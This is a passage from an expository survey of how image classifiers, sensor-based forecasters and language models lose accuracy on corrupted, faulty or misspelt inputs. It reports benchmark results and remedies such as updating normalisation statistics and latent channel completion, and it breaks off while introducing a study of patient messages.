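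Later training methods transferred better. AugMix combines several random edits of each training image and trains the network to give similar answers for all the versions. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through other neural networks with altered weights. Neither method trains on ImageNet-C's own corruptions, but together they raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 58.1%. This is compatible with the results of Geirhos and colleagues, who tested transfer to two particularly difficult kinds of noise, whereas ImageNet-C averages over 15 corruptions. The improvement suggests that the variety of edits matters more than training on any particular fault.

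### Normalisation statistics that no longer fit

Some of the loss has a more mechanical cause, which developers can correct without retraining. An image network processes a photograph in layers. Each layer contains many feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Many networks keep these numbers in a steady range with batch normalisation, which subtracts each map's average and divides by its standard deviation, so later layers receive values centred on 0 with a spread of about 1. During training, the network calculates the average and standard deviation from each small batch of images. Afterwards it normally uses fixed estimates from the whole training set.

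Suppose a feature map has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs. A fairly strong response of 3 is normalized to (3 − 2) ÷ 1 = 1. If noise triggers the same pattern detector all over the image, the average might rise to 5 and the standard deviation to 2. A response one standard deviation above average would then be 7. The old statistics would normalize it to (7 − 2) ÷ 1 = 5, a value that later layers rarely received in training. Using statistics from the noisy images instead gives (7 − 5) ÷ 2 = 1, as before.

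Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C. It needs no labels, only images with the same corruption. Statistics from a handful of images are unreliable, so they blended old and new:

average used = (N × training average + n × new average) ÷ (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the training average keeps. The same formula applies to the variance. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 1/17, but that was enough to lower ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without blending, the corrected network needed about eight images to beat the uncorrected one, and 16 to 32 to get most of the gain.

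The correction also helped networks that had already trained on more varied images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50.

| Training | No correction | Statistics from 8 images | Statistics from thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| Repainted images | 45.2% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |

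Updating the statistics recovered 11.5 of the 37 points the ordinary network had lost. Schneider and colleagues take this as evidence that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images. Combining varied training with updated statistics gave the largest gain, but accuracy was still about 12 points below the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* independently found that updating the statistics improves results significantly.

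The method assumes that the new images share a fault, as they would if they came from a camera with a dirty lens or a car driving through a long sandstorm. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one set of averages cannot fit fog, noise and blur at once. The correction also fails when the difficulty lies in the scene rather than the image quality. The error rate stayed above 99% on unaltered photographs that researchers had selected because networks misclassify them.

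Networks without batch normalisation also have this problem. Two such versions of ResNet-50 had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, slightly better than the uncorrected original but much worse than the corrected one, at 62.2. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the weights of these networks encode the old statistics, which makes the mismatch harder to fix.

The distance between the old and new statistics can also signal a loss of accuracy, because it grows with the error rate and can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Schneider and colleagues could predict accuracy to within 1 or 2 points if they had measured how the network responds to that type of corruption. If they had measured only a related type, such as another kind of blur, the predictions were off by 5 to 15 points.

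### Large pretrained models

New statistics made little difference to networks trained on far more photographs. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Its mCE was 51.7 before the correction and 51.6 after. For a larger version, the correction raised the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Such a large collection probably contains many dark, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so corrupted images differ less from the training data.

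Models from 2025 lose much less accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model from Meta and compares it with other large models on ImageNet-C. The researchers left each pretrained model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using clean ImageNet photographs. The last two columns of the table below convert the mCE into approximate accuracy, with the 2015 network included for comparison.

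| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy on corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 39% | 37 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | about 74% | 14 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | about 76% | 13 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | about 81% | 6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | about 82% | 7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | about 85% | 4 |

Accuracy on clean images and robustness to corruption have both risen over ten years, but among recent models, clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but corruption lowers its accuracy about three times as much. The figures come from Meta, which developed DINOv3, and the recent models received larger input images than ResNet-50, so the comparison with that 2015 model is only approximate. The differences among the recent models are too large for these caveats to matter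 much.

The type of training doesn't explain the differences either. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned from images with text. But PEcore is nearly as robust as DINOv3, and two other models trained only on images, Web-DINO and Franca, have mCEs of 31.2 and 40.0.

A model's size has no consistent effect on how stable it is when images are corrupted. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much corrupting an image changes a model's internal description of it. Larger versions of DINOv2 were more stable than smaller ones, but larger versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with text, were generally less stable.

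Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy under nine corruptions, averaged over a range of strengths. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4% without corruption, and the drops ranged from 1.1 points (contrast) to 9.4 points (frosted-glass blur). DINOv2 started at 86.6%, and its drops ranged from 0.2 points (contrast) to 4.4 points (defocus blur). Gaussian noise lowered the two models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 0.9 points, respectively. Noise was the most damaging group of corruptions in 2019, but blur does more harm to these models, at least at the strengths tested.

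Blur also lowers the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, two families of openly available models, on difficult questions that come with pictures. At high severity, the most damaging corruption for each model lowered its score by between 9.6 and 12.3 points. This was zoom blur for the InternVL3.5 models, while for Gemma 3 zoom blur tied with an enlargement effect. Higher severity did not always cause a larger drop. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered Gemma 3's score by 8.9 points and the medium version by only 4.6, though some of that difference may be chance.

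Accuracy can still drop suddenly in recent models. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models that answer questions using both an image and retrieved text. With the image alone, accuracy fell gradually under moderate blur and then collapsed under heavy blur. When the researchers added misleading documents as well, every model lost more accuracy than the sum of the separate losses from blur and misleading documents. Presumably, a model that cannot make out the image relies more on the text, so misleading text does more damage than it would with a clear image.

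*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions in which robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy on clean images. This agrees with the Meta figures. A developer choosing between recent models therefore has to test them on corrupted images, since the usual accuracy rankings don't reliably predict robustness.

### Passing hard images to a larger model

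Large models take a lot of computation to run, so some systems use a cascade. A small model classifies each image first and gives its answer a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it passes the image to a large model. This approach depends on the small model giving low scores to the images it gets wrong, and corruption can make the scores less reliable.

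Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, built such cascades for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). They trained both models on clean images, adjusted the small one to be less confident when wrong, and fixed the threshold at 0.7. On clean images, the cascades were nearly as accurate as the large model alone and caused about 60% of the large model's carbon emissions on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100.

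| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, clean | 75.2% | 35.7% |
| Large model alone, clean | 94.1% | 77.1% |
| Cascade, clean | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Cascade, mildest noise | about 58% | about 46% |
| Cascade, strongest noise | about 38% | about 10% |

The two cascades failed for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, the large model remained much more accurate than the small one, but the cascade became worse at choosing which images to send it. Mitra and colleagues score this choice on a scale where 0 means picking images at random and 1 means picking ideally. Noise lowered the score from 0.69 to about 0.35. On CIFAR-100, strong noise pushed both models below 10% accuracy, so sending images to the large model no longer helped, however well the small model chose them.

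A further test used sequences of 30 frames with gradual changes, such as increasing blur or snow. Cascade accuracy fell to 80–85% on CIFAR-10 and 51–59% on CIFAR-100, but the answers changed less from frame to frame than before, which an operator could easily mistake for reliability. As the small model got worse, the cascade relied on it more, passing on 34–39% of images on CIFAR-10, down from 50.5%, and about 60% on CIFAR-100, down from 78.7%.

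In these sequences, the cascade used less energy as image quality fell. Confidence usually falls with image quality, so the cascade should have passed on more images and used more energy. Neither its lower energy use nor its steadier answers would reveal this silent failure. Mitra and colleagues propose adapting the threshold to degraded inputs, but have not yet tested it. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold for poor images would restore the use of the large model but take more energy. On CIFAR-100 under strong noise, it would take more energy and gain almost nothing unless the developers also replaced the large model with a more robust one.

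## Forecasts from faulty sensors

A forecasting model usually works from a series of past readings rather than a single one. If its input covers the last 96 hours, a bad reading stays in that input for four days. When a model combines data from many sensors, one sensor's fault can also affect the forecasts for the others.

Windmann and colleagues measured such damage with a benchmark called SensorFault-Bench, which uses four sets of hourly readings. Every model receives the last 96 hours of readings from all the sensors in a set.

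| Dataset | Input series | What the model forecasts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality at a Beijing station | 12 | Fine-particle pollution | 6 hours |
| A wind turbine | 65 | Power output | 6 hours |
| An electricity transformer | 7 | All 7 series | 96 hours |
| Freeway traffic | 862 | All 862 series | 96 hours |

The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time. Three kinds of fault alter the recorded values, their timing or their availability.

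| Kind | Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Offset (the paper's "Drift") | Every reading is 0.75 standard deviations too high |
| Value | Attenuation | Swings shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Value | Noise | Random errors are as large as the sensor's ordinary variation |
| Value | Spike | One reading is 7.5 standard deviations too high |
| Timing | Stretching | Half of the history runs at a fifth of its true speed |
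| Timing | Compression | Half of the history runs ten times too fast, and the last value repeats if the data run out |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | One old reading repeats for almost the whole history |
| Availability | Missing data | Every sensor loses half of its history, and the last reading before the gap fills it |

Missing data affects all sensors at once. The other simulated faults affect a random selection of sensors, from one at the lowest severity to half at the highest. Real faults can affect more than half. In one episode that Windmann and colleagues cite, a low battery affected every temperature sensor on a buoy.

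### Results by model

The next table gives each model's clean error, its error under the fault that raised it most, and the degradation ratio between the two. Each test draws a severity at random between 0 and 1, so the figures reflect faults of average severity. GRU is a recurrent network that processes the history one step at a time. ModernTCN is a convolutional network that applies the same filters across the whole history, and TSMixer consists of simple, fully connected layers. The reference forecaster repeats the last reading for the air quality and turbine datasets, and the previous day for the other two.

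| Model | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
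| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On three of the four datasets, the model with the lowest error on clean data did not have the lowest error under sensor faults. ModernTCN was best on clean turbine data, but GRU was best under faults. PatchTST had the lowest error on clean transformer and traffic data, but DLinear and ModernTCN overtook it under faults. The same models ranked first when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training twice with different random starting points.

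In these cases, however, choosing the model with the lowest error on clean data would have led to an error under faults only 3% to 8% higher than the best available. When Windmann and colleagues sampled mild faults more often, the model that did best on clean data also did best under faults on every dataset except the transformer's.

An unlucky training run can do more harm. In one of PatchTST's three runs on the Beijing data, a spike in a single reading more than tripled the model's error. Windmann and colleagues examined the 14 versions of the model from that run that had scored within 3% of the best on clean validation data. The four that combined a wide internal layer with a high learning rate had an average degradation ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. The two groups' errors on clean data were 0.340 and 0.336, so the usual test could hardly have distinguished them,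 but running the fault tests on a handful of finalists would have.

### Chronos-2 and other pretrained forecasters

Without any training for these tasks, Chronos-2 was about as accurate on the Beijing data as simply repeating the last reading, and slightly less accurate than that on the turbine data. Its ratios on both were the second lowest of the seven, but a low ratio is less impressive when a model's error is already high on clean data. On the transformer and traffic data, its error on clean data was respectable, but its ratio was the highest of the seven.

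Stuck sensors did the most damage in both cases. On the traffic data, they raised Chronos-2's error by 91%, compared with at most 12% for value faults and at most 32% for timing faults. A stuck sensor produces a flat line with nothing to mark it as a fault. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has only the surrounding readings to indicate whether a flat stretch is real, whereas the other models have trained on that dataset's normal behaviour. They did not test this explanation.

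*$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another pretrained forecaster, gives it some indirect support. In the paper's test, the software marked missing readings as missing instead of filling them in. With 75% of the history missing in continuous blocks, Chronos-2's error rose by only 22%. That measure grows with the size of a forecast error, not its square, so the equivalent degradation ratio would be roughly 1.5. The datasets also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

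Two other studies found pretrained forecasters fragile in different ways. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters, including the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, but the three pretrained models had the three highest errors under faults. Their errors grew several hundredfold, so the faults must have been far harsher than those in SensorFault-Bench. *TS-Fault* suggests that pretraining builds in assumptions of smoothness, regular cycles and sensors that move together, which help on clean data but cause errors when a fault breaks them.

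*EIDOS* (2026) added noise to the input histories of a large forecasting benchmark. Chronos-2's error rose by 51% when the noise was 0.8 times each series' standard deviation, and it doubled under frequent random spikes. Chronos-2 lost less accuracy to noise in SensorFault-Bench, probably because at least half of the sensors there were always clean.

### Why noise hurts some forecasts and gaps hurt others

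On the air-quality and turbine data, value faults hurt nearly every model most, and noise was most often the worst fault. On the transformer and traffic data, the worst fault was always a stuck sensor or a gap. The two pairs of datasets differ in several ways at once, including the number of series to forecast and how far ahead the models forecast.

Windmann and colleagues separated these two factors with the transformer data by keeping the same seven inputs but forecasting only the oil temperature instead of all seven series. At 96 hours ahead, this changed the worst fault from a stuck sensor or gap to a value fault for all seven models. At 6 hours ahead, the same change occurred for six models, while the seventh, DLinear, suffered most from attenuation in both cases. The forecast distance mattered much less, changing the most harmful kind of fault for only one model, and only when all seven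 series were targets.

A calculation helps to explain this. The reference forecaster repeats old readings, so any noise in them goes straight into the forecast. At severity s, the noise has a variance of s² and affects about s/2 of the sensors, so on average it adds s³/2 to the MSE. Averaged over severities from 0 to 1, the predicted increase is 0.125 for any dataset. The measured increases were 0.124 for air quality, 0.125 for the turbine and 0.129 for oil temperature 96 hours ahead.

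Adding this amount produces a larger ratio when the clean error is small. Oil temperature changes slowly, so forecasting it 6 hours ahead by repeating the last reading gives a clean error of only 0.021, which noise multiplied by 7.5. When all seven series are forecast, the clean error is 0.465, and an extra 0.125 would raise it by only about a quarter.

Gaps reduce accuracy by removing a pattern that the forecast needs. The benchmark fills each gap with the last reading before it, which is nearly right for a quantity that changes slowly, such as oil temperature. The other six transformer series measure electrical load, which rises and falls over the day, as traffic does. Filling a gap in such a series can put a rush-hour value in the middle of the night. On the traffic data, gaps added 0.267 to the reference forecaster's error, more than twice the 0.125 expected from noise. The loss of the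 daily pattern is probably why gaps matter more when fast-changing series are among the targets, although Windmann and colleagues caution that an experiment on one dataset does not explain the differences between datasets.

The benchmark may also understate how much gaps harm forecasts in live use. Each gap starts at a random hour and lasts up to 48 hours, so the most recent reading is missing in only about 1% to 2% of cases. But a river gauge that fails in a flood may still be down when the forecast is due.

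### Remedies for sensor faults

Windmann and colleagues tried seven remedies on the five models they had trained themselves. The table shows the average change in the degradation ratio, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Remedy | How it works | Air quality | Turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on small input changes chosen to do the most harm | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
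| Randomized training | Trains on randomly disturbed inputs | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | Trains on seven simulated faults that are not in the test | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | Combines the forecasts of several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomized smoothing | Combines forecasts from several noisy copies of the input | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
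| Adaptive robust loss | Changes how heavily large errors count in training | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | Rescales each series by its own recent average and spread | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

No remedy helped reliably on every dataset. The table shows an improvement from fault augmentation in every column, but on the air-quality and turbine data it helped in some training runs and hurt in others.

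Adversarial and randomized training helped most where value faults did the most damage. Both make a model react less strongly to small changes in its input, which protects well against noise but helps little when a day of data is missing. On the air-quality data, the five models' ratios averaged 1.38, so adversarial training removed more than a third of the degradation. Randomized training lowered the ratio slightly more but raised error on clean data by 0.026, so it reduced error under faults by only 0.018, compared with 0.038 for adversarial training.

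On the traffic data, most of the gain from fault augmentation came from PatchTST, whose ratio fell by 0.174. The ratios of GRU and TSMixer rose slightly. The simulated faults included short bursts of lost data, which may have helped PatchTST handle the longer gaps in the test. Ensembles lowered error on clean data for all four datasets but barely changed the ratios.

The remedy RevIN reduced error on clean data but made the model less robust to faults. Clean error fell by 0.045 on the transformer data and 0.063 on the traffic data, while error under faults rose by 0.010 and 0.071. The ratio of error under faults to clean error therefore rose partly because the model did worse under faults, not only because clean error fell.

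The likely cause is RevIN's rescaling, which subtracts each series' recent average before the model makes its forecast and adds it back afterwards. For example, a sensor that alternates between 0 and 10 has an average of 5. If it sticks at 10 for half of the history, the average rises to 7.5, and the rescaling alone centres the forecast 2.5 too high. Windmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not isolate the effect.

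Schneider and colleagues found that updating the statistics from corrupted inputs helped the image networks they tested. Those networks only had to classify images, so they did not need to restore the input's original level. A forecast has to include the level, and RevIN takes it from the faulty readings.

### Why uncertainty can fall when data are missing

Errors like these are more dangerous when the model's uncertainty doesn't rise with them. In Subramanian's study of footsteps, a Transformer's uncertainty fell by 54% when sensor averages replaced the readings at half of the time steps, even though its error more than tripled to 0.61. The data came from 18 force signals recorded under the feet of 165 people as they walked, about half of whom had Parkinson's disease. Each model used 1.28 seconds of readings to forecast the force over about the next third of a second.

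Losing whole sensors had a similar effect. With half the sensors replaced by their averages, the Transformer's error was 0.65 and its uncertainty was 60% lower than on complete data. With three quarters replaced, its uncertainty was 73% lower. A GRU's uncertainty also fell, even though its error with half the sensors missing reached 0.91, close to that of always guessing the average.

An average is an ordinary value for a sensor to report, so a history full of averages contains nothing unusual for a model to react to. Subramanian's method of estimating uncertainty, which compares runs with random parts of the model switched off, makes this problem worse because developers usually rescale inputs so that the average is 0, and switching off a part that passes on a 0 changes nothing.

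Suppose a prediction is the sum of many weighted readings of similar size, and each run drops a few at random. Each reading contributes equally to the variance between runs, so replacing half the readings with 0 halves the variance, and replacing three quarters cuts it by three quarters. These figures are close to the falls Subramanian measured. A Transformer is much more complicated than a sum, so the match may be partly luck, but the example shows how false confidence can arise. The spread between runs reflects how strongly the model responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs are real.

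The uncertainty estimates were not much use on complete data either. For an average person, the correlation between the Transformer's uncertainty and its error was only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Discarding the less certain half of the forecasts should have lowered the average error of the rest. It did for the GRU, from 0.200 to 0.183, but the Transformer's error rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.182.

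The result is therefore evidence against one low-compute method of estimating uncertainty. Subramanian did not test methods that need more computation, such as comparing several separately trained networks, and the gaps in the data were artificial. Software that fills in missing values can provide a simpler warning by counting how many it has filled.

### Replacing failed detectors

The software can also repair the forecast using its record of which sensors have failed. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* on networks of Californian highway detectors that record traffic flow every five minutes.

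The starting point is SOFTS, a forecaster that combines data from all the detectors in a network. It converts each detector's last eight hours of data into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and pools the embeddings into one summary. It then forecasts each detector's traffic from that detector's own embedding and the summary. With every detector working, SOFTS had 39% to 63% less error than PatchTST, which here forecasts each detector's traffic from its own history alone.

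The shared summary also spreads faults. When a detector fails, the usual software replaces its readings with the detector's average from the training data. SOFTS embeds that average as if it were a real reading, and the summary carries the error into the forecasts for detectors that still work.

Latent channel completion replaces a failed detector's embedding with one predicted from the embeddings of the working detectors. The model learns to do this during training, when a random 30% of detectors are hidden and it predicts their embeddings from the rest. It is also trained to forecast with both real and predicted embeddings, so that it stays accurate when no detector has failed.

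Shabanpour and colleagues kept half of each network's detectors working throughout and measured error only on those. The table shows how much lower the error was than PatchTST's, before and after all the other detectors failed.

| Network | Detectors | SOFTS, all working | SOFTS, half dark | With completion, all working | With completion, half dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 42.9% | −7.4% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
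| PEMS04 | 307 | 62.8% | 35.8% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 40.2% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, the failures raised the unmodified model's error by 88% and left it less accurate than PatchTST. With completion, the error rose by only 2%. On PEMS08, forecasts for the working detectors unexpectedly improved when the others failed. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, so chance may have affected the results.

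A more obvious repair is to estimate the failed detectors' readings from the working ones with a linear formula, then pass the estimates to SOFTS. When half the detectors had failed, this lowered error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with substituting averages. Latent channel completion lowered it by a further 13.9% and 28.6% on the same datasets.

An embedding may be easier to predict than the readings because the completion step trains together with the forecaster and can learn relationships that a linear formula cannot express. Shabanpour and colleagues argue that the reason is the embedding's fewer dimensions, but this is less likely because an embedding in their set-up has 512 numbers and the history has only 96 readings.

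The benefit came partly from giving the model a list of failed detectors, not just from training it with some detectors hidden. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld the list from the same trained model, so that it relied on averages instead, its error with half the detectors out was 31% to 38% higher.

Completion can preserve the accuracy gained by linking series, so it helps little when that gain is small. On a network of electricity customers, linking reduced error by only 4.4% to begin with, and completion made no measurable difference. Shabanpour and colleagues therefore advise operators to compare linked and unlinked forecasters on complete data first, and to use the unlinked one if the margin is small. This advice applies to forecasts for sensors that still work. An unlinked model has no protection when its own sensor fails. In SensorFault-Bench, where faulty sensors were among the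 targets, PatchTST's error on the traffic data rose by 68%.

Completion helps less in short outages because it doesn't use the detector's readings from before it failed. Its error was 47% lower than that of repeating the detector's last reading when the whole eight-hour history was missing, but only 9.4% lower when just the last quarter of the history was missing.

The method also needs a correct list of failed detectors. Detectors stuck on a plausible value are harder to identify than silent ones, and stuck sensors were the fault that degraded Chronos-2's forecasts most. The failures in these tests were scattered at random across each network. A power cut would silence neighbouring detectors together, including those whose readings could best replace each other's, and it might well coincide with unusual traffic. Shabanpour and colleagues suggest testing the method on records of real outages.

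## Language models given misspelt or incomplete messages

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, much of it informal and full of mistakes. This makes them fairly tolerant of occasional typing errors, but they still lose accuracy when errors are frequent or affect an important word. Missing facts are a separate problem, because a model can often correct "meltde" to "melted" but cannot recover a symptom that a patient never mentioned.

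### How a typo changes the input

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the model turns each one into an embedding. Common words are usually single tokens. A misspelling such as "porblem" is probably not on the list, so the tokenizer cuts it into shorter pieces, and the model has to work out from the context that together they mean "problem". By contrast, adding "um" to a sentence makes it longer but leaves the other tokens intact.

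Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of change in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. In one version, they put one typo in 10% of the words, either by replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. In another, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first four models answered 1,000 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answered 100.

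| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% | 67% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97% | 93% | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 96% | 87% | 73% | not tested |

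Fillers had almost no effect on accuracy, so the extra length did not cause the losses. The four smaller models lost less accuracy, 5 to 12 points, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. A passage often repeats or implies the fact that a misspelling obscures, while a maths problem usually gives each number once.

Zhu and colleagues also found that fragments of misspelt words receive an unusually large share of a model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. On 100 maths problems, they replaced parts of the models' processing of the misspelt text with the matching parts from the clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the clean embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both embeddings and attention recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further, presumably because the model then gave more weight to the right positions,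 but the words there were still damaged.

### Why the measured losses differ

Models lose some accuracy in maths because typos can remove information needed to solve the problem. If a typo turns 48 into 84, nothing in the problem shows that the number is wrong, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly still gets the wrong answer. When character swaps changed a number, 77% of the answers that the four smaller models had originally got right became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps changed only words.

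*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) left all numbers intact and found much smaller losses. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words contained a typo, then dropped steeply. When every word had a typo, accuracy on GSM8K was 30 to 40 points lower. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, because readers can usually work out a word from context when one letter is wrong, but not when three are. Damaged numbers cannot explain the whole difference between the studies, since a third of the answers in the first study changed even when the numbers were intact.

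The two studies also found different effects from letting a model reason at length before answering. In Hu and colleagues' test of Qwen3 8B on 164 maths problems, reasoning cut the loss caused by neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8. In the other study, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's average loss over four kinds of task from 9.3 points to 14.7. Damaged numbers might explain the larger loss in maths, but GPT-5.4 also lost more with reasoning when choosing how a passage continues, a task in which numbers rarely matter. With only 100 questions per task, chance may account for some of the difference.

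Larger models lose accuracy too. Llama 3.3 70B lost 1 point on GSM8K from neighbouring-key errors but 13 from swapped characters. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when the researchers altered words or added surrounding text, but that rephrasing a question in clean language reduced accuracy comparatively little.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, provide some evidence that training on messy text helps models handle typos. They gave Gemma 3 4B maths problems with about four typos for every ten words. It scored 42.7% when the typos imitated real keyboard slips, but 26.0% when they ignored the keyboard layout. The researchers suggest that the model's training text already contained realistic typos. The model scored 36.2% with errors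 taken from Wikipedia's edit history, though some of those edits changed the meaning as well as the spelling.

The effect of typos also depends on the language. With one typo for every ten words, Qwen3 models lost 5.6% of their average score in English and 17.5% in Bengali, which is much rarer in training text. The amount of training text is not the only factor, since Gemma 3 models lost 11.9% in Russian, which has plenty.

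Correcting the spelling first worked poorly in Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy in one of four tests and 13% in another, but lowered accuracy further in the other two by substituting real but incorrect words. A wrong correction can be worse than a typo because it no longer looks like an error. When the model corrected the text itself, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions with neighbouring-key errors fell from 73% to 13%, because it also rewrote parts of the passage it needed to answer them. The denoising program for photographs failed in a similar way, by removing details along with the noise.

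### Dictated messages

Speech-recognition software makes different mistakes from a typist. It may write "there" for "their", leave out punctuation or record every hesitation. Some dictation tools use a language model to tidy up what the speaker said. Hu and colleagues imitated these effects by altering written questions. The five models they tested had an average accuracy of 71.8% on the original GSM8K questions, and the table gives the average change in accuracy on the altered ones.

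| Change to the question | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Words replaced by others that sound alike | −1.0 |
| Missing spaces between words | −1.0 |
| No capitals or punctuation | −2.2 |
| Fillers added | −3.4 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | −4.2 |
| Rewritten as casual speech | −5.7 |
| Casual speech with the fillers removed | −6.2 |
| Casual speech condensed into concise text | −26.3 |

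Removing the fillers from casual speech did not help, so most of the damage probably came from the rewording. Condensing the question was by far the most harmful change. It shortened questions from about 41 words to 26 on average, and sometimes removed facts needed for the answer. Across the study's six tests, condensing lowered accuracy by 24% relative to the original questions. When Hu and colleagues counted only condensed questions that another language model judged to have kept their meaning, the loss was 15%, so much of the harm seems to come from missing content. Reasoning did not make up for the loss, as Qwen3 8B lost 27.0 points on condensed questions without reasoning and 33.5 with it.

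Zhu and colleagues also found that sound-alike errors did little harm. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93% to 94% on maths problems that contained them and 95% on clean ones. Neither study used recorded speech, so the results do not cover the transcripts a speech recogniser might produce when a caller is shouting over wind or using a bad phone line.

### Typos and spacing in patient messages

Small changes in the wording of a patient's message can alter the medical advice a language model gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The researchers used about 200 messages, including invented questions from cancer patients and real health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways without changing the medical facts, then checked whether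 the model advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic or have something like a laboratory test.

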